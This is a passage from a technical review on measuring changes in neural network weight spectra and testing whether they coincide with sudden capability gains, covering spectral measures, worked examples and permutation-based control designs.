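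A fixed bulk with a few outliers did not describe language models well. Lauditi and colleagues trained six-layer GPT-style models of several widths on 4 billion tokens, compared the spectra before and after, and found that the whole bulk had changed shape. They suggest that the cause is the number of possible outputs. One of their models chose among about 50,000 tokens but was only 768 units wide, so training can add as many patterns as the matrix has room for. Their theory of this case covers only a linear network after a single step, and two snapshots per model can't show when the bulk changed.

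This makes the threshold a weaker guide to pretraining. A skill that forms halfway through a language model's training has to stand out from everything the matrix has already learned, and no theorem here gives the strength it needs for that. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) argues that the threshold is irrelevant because real signals are far above it, by a factor of at least 20 in its experiments, and that the important transition is between one signal and another. But the matrix it analyzes seems to be built from a window of training steps across all parameters, and it allows that the threshold could matter for single small layers or very noisy training, so it doesn't settle the question for individual weight matrices.

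### Waiting for a heavy tail

Theory also tries to predict when a spectrum becomes heavy-tailed, meaning that large singular values are common and not confined to a few outliers. *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics* (Liu, 2026), a single-author preprint, studies how long a network takes to go from an outlier to such a spectrum. It covers 330 runs of a two-layer network that learns from a teacher, using all the training data at every step. Its main criterion combines the tail exponent (the power fitted to the largest eigenvalues) with three other measures. One of the two analyses includes runs that never met the criterion, treating their waiting times as longer than the run, so that the fast runs don't dominate the result.

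Among the runs that did meet it, the waiting time roughly followed

waiting time ∝ gap^(−0.63) × d^0.77

where the gap is the distance between the outlier and the bulk after the first step, and d is the number of inputs. Doubling the gap shortens the wait by about 35%, and doubling the number of inputs lengthens it by about 70%. The fit is moderate, with an R² of 0.68.

The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, mattered even more. Runs with Adam, a common optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, developed heavy tails, but runs with plain gradient descent did not at any of the settings tested, even when they produced an outlier.

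Liu records when the spectrum changes but not when ability improves, so the 330 runs can't show whether the two coincide. A small side experiment on images of handwritten digits suggests they needn't. A simple network trained with a learning rate of 0.01 reached 94.9% test accuracy and never met the heavy-tail criterion. With a learning rate of 0.03, it reached nearly the same accuracy, 95.1%, but met the criterion in every run. The experiment used only two seeds and 40 steps.

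### A new function with the same spectrum

Weak patterns below the threshold don't show in the singular values. Changes to strong patterns can also be missed if only their directions change, as with the small matrix that swapped two coordinates and kept its singular values of 3 and 1. Large matrices have far more room for such changes. A 1,024-by-1,024 matrix has 1,048,576 adjustable numbers but only 1,024 singular values, and the directions u and v account for the remaining degrees of freedom.

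Suppose the pattern has strength 1.0 and its outlier is at 1.41, and training gradually turns u until it is at right angles to its old direction, without changing the strength. The outlier stays at 1.41, but the matrix now sends the same input in a different direction, where another part of the network may be able to use it for the first time. Accuracy could then jump without any change in the singular values.

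Ordinary training steps won't be exact rotations, but they can come close. For a small update ΔW, each singular value changes by approximately

change in σᵢ ≈ uᵢᵀ(ΔW)vᵢ

so only the part of the update that links an input direction to its own output direction counts. Everything that links it to other output directions mainly turns the singular vectors. An update with no preferred direction would put about 1/1,024 of its squared size into the part that changes the singular values. A network can therefore learn a great deal with little spectral change, and studies that track only singular values will miss it.

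### New spectra with the same function

Singular values can also change when the model's behavior does not. For example, an attention head computes how much one token should draw on another by multiplying the first token's vector by a query matrix Q and the second's by a key matrix K, then comparing the results. The score depends on the two matrices only through the product QᵀK. Doubling every entry of Q and halving every entry of K therefore doubles all the singular values of Q and halves all those of K, but leaves the product and the head's behavior unchanged.

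Dividing each spectrum by its sum removes this particular change, because uniform scaling leaves the shape of a spectrum alone. Uneven scaling doesn't. Liu proves the general point for two linear layers with matrices A and B, whose combined effect is BA. For any invertible matrix S,

(BS⁻¹)(SA) = BA

so the network computes the same thing while S can give A almost any spectrum. The same algebra applies to queries and keys. Suppose a head has two internal dimensions, and Q and K both have singular values 1 and 1. One can multiply the first dimension of Q by 10 and the second by 0.1, and do the opposite to K. Both matrices now have singular values 10 and 0.1. Their effective rank has collapsed from 2 to 1.06, and the attention scores are exactly what they were. Some designs restrict the choice of S. Rotary position encoding, for instance, which rotates pairs of dimensions according to a token's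 position, requires both dimensions of a pair to have the same scale.

Such a change does not affect the loss, but weight decay can still cause it. For a given product QᵀK, the sum of squares of Q and K is smallest when the two matrices are equally large, so weight decay tends to even out their sizes. Both spectra can then drift for thousands of steps while the head's behavior stays the same. This drift does not affect the singular values of QᵀK, but a rotation can still change the product's function without changing its spectrum.

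### What can happen at a gain

Under the theory, a spectral change can occur without a gain, a gain can occur without a spectral change, or both can occur together. Even the single growing pattern can produce all three cases. Suppose its strength rises by 0.01 every 100 steps, as before, and the network starts to answer correctly once the pattern is strong enough for a later layer to use. That level need not match the threshold of 0.64.

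If a pattern strength of 0.3 is enough for the gain, the gain comes at step 3,000, when the spectrum still looks random. The outlier appears at step 6,400, when the network gains nothing. If the network needs a strength of 1.5, the gain comes at step 15,000, long after the outlier. The outlier would then look like a precursor of the gain, but a pattern of the same strength that never became useful would have produced the same outlier.

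The two events can coincide if the level the network needs happens to be just above 0.64, but that would reflect the size of the random weights more than the skill. They can also coincide if the pattern grows in a burst, for example from 0.3 to 1.5 within a few hundred steps. Both events then fall in the same window, so their order hardly matters. Of these cases, only the burst gives a reason to expect more spectral change at sudden gains in general than at other times in training.

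## Measuring how much a spectrum changed

If a pattern in the weights grows suddenly, the singular values should change more then than at other times. Testing this means comparing spectra that may each contain hundreds or thousands of values, so most researchers reduce each spectrum to a single number. The common measures respond to different parts of the spectrum, so one can double while another barely changes.

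### The common measures

In the table, σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values of a matrix W, from largest to smallest. Each share p is a singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values. Each λ is a squared singular value, which is also an eigenvalue of the correlation matrix WᵀW.

| Measure | Formula | Responds to | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | σ₁ | The strongest pattern and the overall size of the matrix | Everything below the top |
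| Leading gap | σ₁/σ₂ | One pattern pulling away from the rest | Two top patterns growing together |
| Stable rank | Σσᵢ² / σ₁² | The top pattern's strength relative to the whole matrix | Changes among weak directions |
| Participation ratio | (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴ | How many directions hold most of the squared size | Changes among weak directions |
| Effective rank | exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) | The spread of the whole spectrum | One new outlier in a large matrix |
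| Tail exponent α | 1 + k / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ_min), summed over the k eigenvalues from λ_min up | How quickly the large eigenvalues thin out | The bulk, and whether the tail follows a power law at all |
| Number of outliers | Count of σᵢ above s(√n + √m), for n rows, m columns and noise of standard deviation s | New patterns leaving the bulk | Existing outliers getting stronger |

If a matrix has k equal singular values and the rest are zero, its stable rank, participation ratio and effective rank are all k. When the values are unequal, these measures differ in how much weight they give to the small ones. None of the seven measures changes when only the singular vectors rotate.

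Researchers use the name "effective rank" for several formulas. Mehendale and Chopra use the one in the table, which Roy and Vetterli introduced. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026), an audit of grokking measures, squares the singular values before computing the shares. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reports the entropy without taking its exponential. Effective ranks from different papers are therefore often not comparable.

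### A worked example

If a matrix has singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1, they sum to 8, so their shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The entropy of these shares is 1.213, which gives an effective rank of e^1.213 = 3.36. The squares of the singular values sum to 22, so the stable rank is 22/16 = 1.375. Their fourth powers sum to 274, so the participation ratio is 22²/274 = 1.77. The next table shows how three changes affect these numbers.

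| Measure | 4, 2, 1, 1 | 8, 2, 1, 1 | 4, 2, 1, 0 | 8, 4, 2, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Leading gap, σ₁/σ₂ | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Effective rank | 3.36 | 2.67 | 2.60 | 3.36 |
| Effective rank from squares | 2.28 | 1.44 | 1.95 | 2.28 |
| Stable rank | 1.375 | 1.09 | 1.31 | 1.375 |
| Participation ratio | 1.77 | 1.19 | 1.62 | 1.77 |

Doubling the largest value lowers the effective rank by 21%, and removing the smallest lowers it by 23%, so a similar drop can mean either that one pattern got stronger or that a weak one disappeared. The stable rank distinguishes the two cases because it falls by 20% in the first and only 5% in the second. Of these measures, only the largest singular value changes when all four values double, because the others are ratios. The gap would also double if it were defined as the difference σ₁ − σ₂.

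The measures disagree even more in large matrices. The last section's random 1,024-by-1,024 matrix has a largest singular value of 1.28 and a stable rank of 256. Adding one pattern of strength 1.5 raises the largest singular value to 1.77 and cuts the stable rank to about 134. The effective rank changes by well under 1%, because the pattern accounts for only one of the 1,024 singular values.

Martin and Mahoney saw something similar in a small image classifier. In one 512-by-512 layer, the stable rank fell by about half during training. Their matrix entropy, which is the entropy of the squared shares divided by its maximum, fell only from about 0.92 to just under 0.91. That is a drop of 6% or slightly more in the squared version of effective rank.

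The choice of measure matters just as much when nothing is being learned. Mehendale and Chopra also trained a network without attention on their addition task, and its test accuracy was already 100% at step 20,000. Between then and step 100,000, its largest singular value rose by 95%, from 112 to 218, while its effective rank fell by 9%. Their averages for the size of the matrix imply that its stable rank fell by about 45%. A researcher would therefore find much more background change over these steps using the largest singular value than using effective rank.

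The largest singular value can also change little while the rest of the spectrum collapses. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports one run of a small transformer, trained on sequences of brackets, in which the largest singular value of a query matrix fell from about 1.39 to 1.24 over 20,000 steps while the second fell from 1.36 to less than 0.001. The ratio of the largest to the second rose from 1.02 to over 1,000. When the second value is this close to zero, tiny changes in it cause huge changes in the ratio, so the difference between the two values is the safer measure of the gap.

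### Measures that depend on a fit

The outlier count and the tail exponent both require a judgment about where one part of the spectrum ends. For the outlier count, that point is the Marchenko-Pastur edge, where random matrix theory predicts the bulk ends. Its position depends on the standard deviation of the noise, which nobody knows for a trained matrix.

Martin and Mahoney fitted the edge of the bulk in two ways for one layer of another small image network, combining ten runs. Matching the visible edge gave 9 outliers, while matching the shape of the spectrum just below the edge gave 18. They estimate that chance moves the largest eigenvalue of matrices this size by no more than about 0.02, so the disagreement comes mainly from the fitting. An automatic procedure that switched from the first fit to the second between two checkpoints would report 9 new outliers even if the matrix had hardly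 changed.

The tail exponent α depends on the cutoff λ_min, above which the power law is assumed to hold. The worked example has eigenvalues 16, 4, 1 and 1. With a cutoff of 1, the formula gives α = 1.96, and doubling the largest singular value lowers that to 1.72. Raising the cutoff to 4 in the original matrix changes α more, from 1.96 to 2.44. Four eigenvalues are too few for a real fit, but the same problem arises whenever the tail isn't a clean power law.

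The usual remedy is to try many cutoffs and keep the one with the smallest Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest vertical gap between the fitted and observed cumulative curves. In *Early-stopping for Transformer model training*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this at each epoch they examined in translation models with 9.6 to 19.2 million parameters. The fitted values fluctuated at first and began to settle after about 50 epochs. It is hard to know how much of the early fluctuation came from changes in the matrix rather than from the moving cutoff. For a change score, it is better to fit the same range of eigenvalue ranks at every checkpoint, such as the 100th to the 200th largest.

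### Are the tails really heavy?

The tail exponent comes from Martin and Mahoney's influential account of what training does to weight matrices. Their phases, ordered by how much the learned signal has changed the spectrum, are:

- **Random-like:** the whole spectrum fits the curve for a random matrix, although the matrix may contain a weak signal.
- **Bleeding-out:** a few eigenvalues sit at or just beyond the edge of the bulk.
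- **Bulk plus spikes:** several eigenvalues lie far beyond the edge.
- **Bulk decay:** the bulk starts to lose its random shape, and many eigenvalues spread out above it.
- **Heavy-tailed:** no edge separates bulk from outliers, and the number of eigenvalues falls off slowly with size, roughly as λ^(−α).
- **Rank collapse:** one or a few enormous eigenvalues dominate and most of the others are close to zero. This is the "+1" in their "5+1 phases", and they attribute it to excessive regularization.

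In Martin and Mahoney's account, the spectra of small and older networks develop only a bulk plus spikes, while those of large, well-trained networks become heavy-tailed because their weights are strongly correlated at every scale. They call this heavy-tailed self-regularization, meaning that training itself limits the network's complexity without an added penalty. A smaller α means a heavier tail and, in their view, more self-regularization.

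In their main experiment, they trained a small image network at batch sizes from 500 examples down to 2. As the batch size fell, the spectra moved from random-like to heavy-tailed and test accuracy improved. This experiment compared finished networks, and their picture of one network passing through all the phases in order shows a hypothetical run. In the runs they followed over time, one layer developed outliers within a few epochs and then changed little. The phases describe spectra well, but there is little evidence that sudden gains coincide with transitions between them.

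Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, dispute that the tail of the spectrum follows a power law. They used the Hill estimator, which measures the local slope of the tail on logarithmic axes. A power law has a constant slope, so the estimates should show a flat stretch. Three of the four networks they examined in detail, including the image classifier AlexNet, had no such stretch. The fourth, VGG19, had a slope of about one over a middle range and about two among the largest values. A separate statistical test rejected a power law in six of eight further cases. They concluded that the fitted exponent is a "heuristic tool" for describing spectra, not a genuine property of the tail.

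The later theory concedes part of this. Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025), in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, model the spectra of trained weight matrices as power laws with an exponential cutoff:

density ∝ λ^(−α) · e^(−βλ)

For small β, this looks like a power law over a wide range and then drops off faster. Thamm and colleagues had found that a truncated power law fitted VGG19 better than a pure one. Hodgkinson and colleagues accept that other distributions, such as the log-normal, can be indistinguishable from power laws in practice.

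They still claim that the spectra are heavy-tailed and that their shape is informative. Thamm and colleagues had questioned whether trained matrices belong to any family of heavy-tailed random matrices. The new theory uses a family of matrices whose individual entries need not be heavy-tailed. The spectrum's heavy tails come from structure in the matrix, which weakens the repulsion between neighboring eigenvalues.

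This is a reasonable defense of the general idea, but it makes α harder to interpret as a measure of change. If the real tail has two parameters, fitting a pure power law mixes them, so α can change because β did. He and colleagues' test would not catch this, since it compares the power law only with a plain exponential, which is a weak alternative. α can still describe how a tail changed, provided the fitting range stays fixed and nobody treats crossing a value such as α = 2 as an event in itself.

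### The change score

For a measure m and a window of w steps centered on step t, a simple change score is

change(t) = |ln m(t + w/2) − ln m(t − w/2)|

Because of the logarithm, the score measures proportional change, so a matrix whose value falls from 100 to 80 gets the same score as one whose value falls from 10 to 8. In the worked example, doubling the largest singular value gives a score of 0.69 for that value, 0.39 for the participation ratio and 0.23 for both stable rank and effective rank. These scores aren't on a common scale, so each measure needs its own comparison with control windows. The plain difference is better for outlier counts because they can be zero.

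The absolute value stops a rise in one run from canceling a fall in another when scores are averaged, but a study should also report the direction. The score also ignores changes inside the window, so a measure that jumps and then returns to its starting value scores zero. Adding up the absolute changes between consecutive checkpoints would detect the jump, but it would also add up the noise, and the total would depend on the number of checkpoints.

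One can also compare whole spectra, which avoids having to choose a summary in advance:

distance(t) = ½ Σ |pᵢ(t + w/2) − pᵢ(t − w/2)|

As before, pᵢ is the i-th largest singular value's share of the total. The result, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the total that has moved to a different rank. It is 0.17 when the largest value in the example doubles, 0.125 when the smallest disappears, and 0 when all four double.

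Martin and Mahoney rejected the plain distance between the current and initial weights because it is sensitive to a matrix's overall size. Dividing by the sum removes that sensitivity, though overall size can still be worth tracking separately. Like effective rank, the whole-spectrum distance barely increases when a large matrix gains one outlier, so it is best used alongside a measure of the top of the spectrum, such as stable rank.

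### How long the window should be

A long window includes more of the background change, and a short one may miss the gain. Suppose a measure drifts by 1% every 1,000 steps throughout training, and changes by an extra 5% over 500 steps when the gain begins.

| Window length | Change with the burst | Change without it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 steps, inside the burst | 2.75% | 0.25% | 11 |
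| 1,000 steps | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| 10,000 steps | 15% | 10% | 1.5 |

The shortest window gives the largest ratio, but only if the researcher knows when the burst happens to within about 100 steps. If the estimate is off by 500 steps, that window contains only background. A sensible window is therefore about as long as the gain plus the uncertainty in its timing, and no shorter than the spacing between checkpoints. For most of a Pythia run, this means at least 1,000 steps.

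Smoothing also limits how short a measurement window can be. Mehendale and Chopra recorded their transformer's effective rank every 250 steps and looked for the steepest fall in a five-step moving average. "Five-step" probably means five recorded values, in which case the average covers 1,000 steps, and a change measured over a shorter window would mostly reflect the smoothing.

Onset and control windows should have the same length. Dividing each score by the number of steps does not reliably correct for unequal lengths, because steady drift grows in proportion to elapsed time but random drift grows only with its square root. In a window four times as long, steady drift would be four times as large but random drift only twice as large.

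A window centered on the onset of a capability gain can show that the spectrum changed around that time, but a claim that the change precedes the gain needs a window that ends before the onset. Any single window length is partly arbitrary, so a careful study would choose two or three lengths in advance and report the results for all of them.

### Weights, activations and updates

Researchers use the word "spectral" for at least three objects. The first is the weight spectrum discussed so far. The second is the activation spectrum, which consists of the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of a layer's outputs over a set of inputs. The third is the update spectrum, which describes the recent path of training. It consists of the singular values of a matrix whose rows are the last several weight changes, each flattened into a vector.

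The activation spectrum depends on the inputs as well as the weights. The matrix in the earlier example triples the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. If the inputs vary only in the second coordinate, so do the outputs, and the activation spectrum has one nonzero value. If the inputs vary in both coordinates, it has two, although the weights are the same.

*Spectral Lens* (Liu, Paquette and Sous, 2026) studied the activation spectra of language models with 12 to 48 layers, using the same held-out text throughout. Runs with different batch sizes had systematically different spectra even at the same loss. Changing only the seed made much less difference, though this was checked at only one batch size. The tail of the spectrum early in training also predicted which batch sizes would need the fewest tokens. This preprint is good evidence that activations contain information the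 loss doesn't, but it doesn't show that the weight spectra differed in the same way.

Their exponent, also called α, is a different quantity from the one for weights. It is the rate at which eigenvalues shrink with rank, so that the j-th largest is proportional to j^(−a) (writing a for their exponent). For an exact power law, the two are related by

α = 1 + 1/a

A heavier tail therefore means a smaller α in work on weights and a larger one in *Spectral Lens*.

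Update spectra can differ from weight spectra. If ten successive updates are tiny and identical, the matrix of those updates has only one nonzero singular value, the most concentrated spectrum possible, even though the weights have barely changed. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) calls weight and update matrices "fundamentally different matrices with different spectra" and compares update spectra in 12 runs that grokked and 12 that only memorized. Over windows of ten updates, the leading gap ratio averaged 1.40 before grokking and 2.83 in the memorizing runs, so updates were more concentrated in the memorizing runs.

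For weights, the difference goes the other way. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking*, networks that grokked the bracket task ended with leading gaps of up to 1.89 in their query matrices, while the gaps in runs that didn't grok stayed between 0.03 and 0.14. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* suggests that weight decay explains both differences, because it opens the gap in the weights and removes the weaker directions from the updates. In all three of these preprints, the comparison runs had no weight decay, so the differences can't be attributed to grokking alone. They do show that a gap in one spectrum doesn't reliably indicate a gap in the other.

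Thamm and colleagues recommend a fourth matrix, the difference W − W₀ between the trained weights and the starting weights. They trained an image classifier while keeping its weights close to their starting values. It reached 50.4% test accuracy, against 55.2% with ordinary training, but the spectrum of the layer they examined still looked almost purely random. The difference matrix showed a random bulk plus a few strong directions. Resetting that layer to its starting weights lowered accuracy only to 42.3%, so most of the network's accuracy did not depend on what the layer had learned. Still, subtracting an earlier checkpoint can reveal learning that the larger random part of the weights would hide. A sudden change in the difference matrix would be evidence that the weights changed in a structured way, but not that their spectrum changed.

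### The entry-shuffle test

Randomly shuffling a matrix's entries and recomputing the spectrum is a simple way to check whether the original spectrum contains any structure. Shuffling keeps every number, including any unusually large ones, but destroys their arrangement in rows and columns. If the original spectrum has larger outliers than many shuffled copies, the arrangement must be responsible. Outliers that remain after shuffling, which some researchers call correlation traps, come from a few very large entries.

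Liu (2026), in *A Full Adam Theorem for Spectral Heavy-Tail Onset*, a single-author technical report, applied the test to two finished language models. In 159 of 168 matrices from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and 23 of 24 from Pythia-70M, the ten largest eigenvalues held a greater share of the total than they did after shuffling. The tail exponent was also lower than in the shuffled versions, meaning the tail was heavier, in 162 of the Qwen matrices and all 24 Pythia matrices.

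Liu describes this as a static check, and it can't measure how much a spectrum changed. Nearly every matrix in a trained network passes, whatever the network's capabilities. A matrix that acquired all its structure in the first 1% of training would pass at every later checkpoint, including those before and after a sudden gain.

Shuffling the weights at every checkpoint can still help with timing. Subtracting a measure's average shuffled value from its real value gives the part that comes from how the weights are arranged. A change score computed on that difference excludes changes that come only from the sizes of individual entries. It still includes changes from structure that the network was acquiring anyway at that stage of training, and only a comparison with other windows can remove those.

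## Comparing the change with time-matched controls

Researchers cannot repeat a training run with only the capability gain removed, so they have to compare the change score at the onset with scores from control windows that contain no onset. These windows can come from other times in the same run or from other runs, and the choice can determine the result.

### The test, step by step

1. Before looking at any spectra, write down the onset rule, the matrix, the spectral measure, the window length and the rule for choosing controls.
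2. Date the gain and compute the change score in the window around it.
3. Compute the same score in each control window.
4. Rank the onset's score among the control scores and convert the rank to a p-value.
5. Correct for the number of tests.

The p-value is the chance of a rank at least this high if the gain made no difference to the spectrum:

p = (1 + number of controls at least as large) / (1 + number of controls)

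If 3 of 99 controls score at least as high as the onset, p is (3 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.04. *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* (Yuan and Shou, 2024) explains that the added ones account for the original observation. The onset window belongs in the count because, if the gain made no difference, it is like any other window. With 19 controls, p can't fall below 1/20, or 0.05, however large the change at the onset. A p-value doesn't measure the size of an effect, so a study should also report how far the onset's score exceeds the typical control's.

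All of this assumes that if the gain had no effect, the onset window would be equally likely to have any rank. Whether that is true depends on the controls.

Other sciences use similar methods. In superposed epoch analysis, geophysicists align many records at the moment of an event, such as a magnetic storm, and average them. Event studies in finance compare a share's return around an announcement with the return expected without one. *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (Liang, Dyson and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a closer precedent, the search for coincidences between two streams of data. Two gravitational-wave detectors sometimes pick up unrelated noise at almost the same moment. To learn how often this happens, physicists shift one detector's record in time, so that real waves no longer line up and the remaining coincidences are accidents. In a study of training,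 one stream would be the spectral changes and the other the record of when the ability appeared.

### Why random steps make bad controls

The simplest controls are windows at random steps of the same run. Liang and colleagues describe a similar choice in a study of floods and epidemics. In that study, Donges and colleagues estimated how many outbreaks would follow a flood by chance, assuming that an outbreak was equally likely at any time. This assumption works if conditions stay the same throughout the record, but conditions change during training.

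The biggest problem with random control steps is early drift, the much faster spectral change that Zhang and colleagues measured near the start of training. A random step usually falls in the long later part of a run, when the spectrum changes slowly. A capability gain that begins early will therefore coincide with more spectral change than nearly all random controls show, even if the gain had no effect on the spectrum.

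The learning rate adds to this because it multiplies every weight update. In language model training, it usually rises at the start and falls later. If it ends at a tenth of its peak, updates near the end are roughly a tenth as large as they would be at the peak rate, and control windows from that stage will have low scores for that reason alone.

Choosing random checkpoints instead of random steps creates a different bias when the checkpoints are unevenly spaced. Pythia has 11 of its 154 checkpoints in the first 512 steps, so 7% of random choices would come from the first 0.4% of training. If each window ran from one checkpoint to the next, some windows would be 1 step long and others 1,000 steps.

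Nearby windows are also too similar to count as separate evidence. Two 1,000-step windows that start 100 steps apart share 90% of their steps, and even windows that don't overlap can resemble each other. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026) measured how much of the next change in an image network's weights lay outside the directions of its recent updates. Measurements from neighboring stretches of training had a median correlation of 0.83 across 30 combinations of network and optimizer. The paper studied weight updates, not spectra, but those updates change the spectra, so a similar correlation seems likely.

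Five hundred control windows from one run may contain about as much information as a few dozen independent ones. *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests* (2026) raises the same issue for programs that recognize people's activities from motion sensors. Each recording yields thousands of overlapping windows, but researchers have to count each person as one observation when they estimate how well a program will work for new people. In a study of training, the equivalent unit is the run, so ten runs provide ten independent onsets, no matter how many windows each run contains.

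Shuffling the individual measurements within a run doesn't solve the problem, because it removes the slow rises and falls of the original series. As Yuan and Shou point out, this makes chance agreement look rarer than it is, so the test produces too many false positives. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about shuffling in studies of how brain activity follows speech and other natural stimuli. Romano and Tirlea (2020), in *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series*, show that shuffling gives an exact test when the observations are independent and identically distributed. If they are only uncorrelated, the error rate can be wrong even in very long series, and the test can indicate a positive correlation when the true one is negative.

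Shifting a whole series in time preserves its slow rises and falls, but it needs another assumption, that the series is stationary. This means that its statistical behavior doesn't change over time. Under that assumption, Liang and colleagues prove that, for an event at time t in a record of length T, the false-positive rate is at most about

(chosen error rate) × (T / distance from t to the nearer end)²

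For an event at the midpoint of the record, the rate can be up to 4 times the chosen one. For an event 2% of the way through, the factor is 2,500, so the formula guarantees nothing. There is also a much better proven guarantee for events near the ends, but it requires the dependence within each series to fade quickly.

Weight spectra are not stationary during training, and induction heads form so early that comparing that period with later ones in the same run could mislead even if the spectra were stationary. Subtracting a smooth trend from the spectral measure would help correct for changes in its average, but the random variation around the trend is probably also larger early in training. Controls from the same step in other runs are safer.

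### What to match on

A good control is the same matrix over the same steps in a run with the same settings but a different seed and no sudden capability gain near those steps. Matching the steps matters most because it controls for early drift, the learning-rate schedule and checkpoint spacing, provided the runs share a schedule and save checkpoints at the same steps.

Runs with other settings are poor controls because they reach the same stage at different times. In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026), nine runs with a weight decay of 1 reached 99% test accuracy at step 3,398 on average, with a standard deviation of 361 steps. Runs with a weight decay of 2 reached it by step 1,528 on average. At step 3,398, the runs with a weight decay of 1 are in the middle of their gain, while those with a weight decay of 2 are typically long past theirs.

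Spectra can differ between networks even before any gain. Mehendale and Chopra counted how many singular directions made up 99% of a matrix's squared size at step 5,000, before any of their networks had generalized. In one matrix, the 29 networks that later generalized averaged 73.5 directions, and the one network that had the same weight decay but never generalized had 75. Among the networks with weaker weight decay, which also never generalized, the counts were 92 and 113. Comparing the 29 successful networks with these weaker-decay ones would therefore show a large difference that had nothing to do with generalizing.

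Controls should also come from the same matrix. In the single-author preprint *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions*, Ding (2026) fitted a curve to the sizes of the individual entries in the weight matrices of 12 language models. The curve's shape parameter starts at about 1.2. Training had moved it by a median of only 0.014 in feed-forward, value and output matrices, but by 0.070, five times as much, in query and key matrices. Ding measured entry sizes rather than singular values, and the models differ in architecture, but the gap still makes it risky to use a feed-forward matrix as the control for a query matrix.

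A study should not match controls on anything that the gain changes. For example, if each control must end its window with the same test loss as the run that gained the ability, the only eligible controls will be runs that also gained it. Matching on training loss at the start of the window avoids this because the gain hasn't happened yet.

With ten runs, each onset has at most nine controls at the same step, so the smallest possible p-value for a single onset is 0.1. Testing all the runs together allows smaller p-values.

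### Swapping onsets between seeds

If the gain affects the spectrum, each run's spectrum should change more at its own onset than at the onsets of its sister runs. A seed-swap test checks this by exchanging onset times between runs while leaving the spectra unchanged. *A test for partial correlation between repeatedly observed nonstationary nonlinear timeseries* (Harris, 2021) describes this kind of test for repeated experiments and calls it session permutation. Because the test doesn't shift any data in time, it doesn't require stationarity, but the runs must be independent.

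In a constructed example, four runs gain an ability at steps 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000, respectively, and continue to step 160,000. The gain has no effect on the spectrum. In every run, the change score is 0.40 at step 2,000 and halves each time the step number doubles, so it is 0.20 at step 4,000, 0.10 at step 8,000 and 0.05 at step 16,000. A typical random step scores about 0.01, the score at the middle of the run.

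The four onsets score 0.19 on average, about 19 times as high as a typical random step. A study that used random steps as controls would probably report a strong link between the gain and the spectrum, although there is none.

The seed-swap test adds up the four runs' scores at their own onsets, which gives 0.75. It then repeats the sum for every possible way of assigning the four onset dates to the four runs. There are 24 assignments, including the true one. Each assignment uses every date once, and all the runs have the same score on a given date, so all 24 totals are 0.75 and p is 24/24, or 1.

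Now suppose that the gain does affect the spectrum and adds 0.05 to each run's score at its own onset. The added amount is in bold:

| Run | Step 2,000 | Step 4,000 | Step 8,000 | Step 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onset at 2,000 | 0.40 + **0.05** | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Onset at 4,000 | 0.40 | 0.20 + **0.05** | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Onset at 8,000 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 + **0.05** | 0.05 |
| Onset at 16,000 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 + **0.05** |

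The total for an assignment now depends on how many runs get their own date:

| Runs with their own onset date | Number of assignments | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 9 | 0.75 |

The true assignment alone has the highest total, so p = 1/24, or about 0.04. The ratio from the comparison with random steps differs little between the two cases, rising from about 19 without an effect to about 24 with one.

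Scores in real runs also vary by chance, and simply adding them up gives too much influence to the early dates, where scores are largest. If scores vary by 20% between runs, the variation at step 2,000 is 0.08, which is larger than the effect. Ranking the runs at each date and adding the ranks gives every onset equal influence.

### How many runs it takes

With n runs, the test's smallest possible p-value is 1/n!, because there are n! possible assignments. That minimum is 0.17 for three runs, 0.008 for five, and 0.0014 for six.

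A stricter criterion can give stronger evidence from the same runs. In the second version of the example, the run that gains the ability at each date also has the highest score of the four at that date. If the runs are independent and the gains are unrelated to the spectra, the probability of this is at most 1/nⁿ for n runs, or 1/256 for four. To see why, hold the spectra fixed and let q₁ be the probability that a random onset falls where run 1 has the highest score, q₂ the same probability for run 2, and so on. These probabilities add up to at most 1. The probability that every run's onset falls where that run has the highest score is q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ, which is largest when each q is 1/n.

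A study that meets the criterion can report a p-value of 1/nⁿ, and one that doesn't can use the ordinary swap test. Checking the criterion first doesn't raise the false-positive rate, because whenever the criterion is met, the true assignment also ranks first in the ordinary test.

These figures assume that the onsets are far enough apart. If two runs share an onset, swapping their dates changes nothing, and the smallest possible p-value doubles. The test can't detect an effect if all the runs share an onset, as would happen with language models whose induction heads all form by the same early checkpoint.

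In many grokking experiments, the onsets are too close together for this test. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) ran ten combinations of settings with five seeds each. The standard deviation of the grokking time was typically 8% of its average, and 18% at most. For an average onset of 10,000 steps, 8% is 800 steps, so windows 1,000 steps long would often overlap. The onsets in Mehendale and Chopra's addition experiment were far more spread out, so it suits the test much better.

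A researcher can train extra runs and keep a set whose onsets are well separated, as long as they choose the runs by onset time alone, before looking at the spectra. Varying the learning rate would also spread out the onsets, but then any difference between the runs could come from the learning rate.

### A signal that follows the step count

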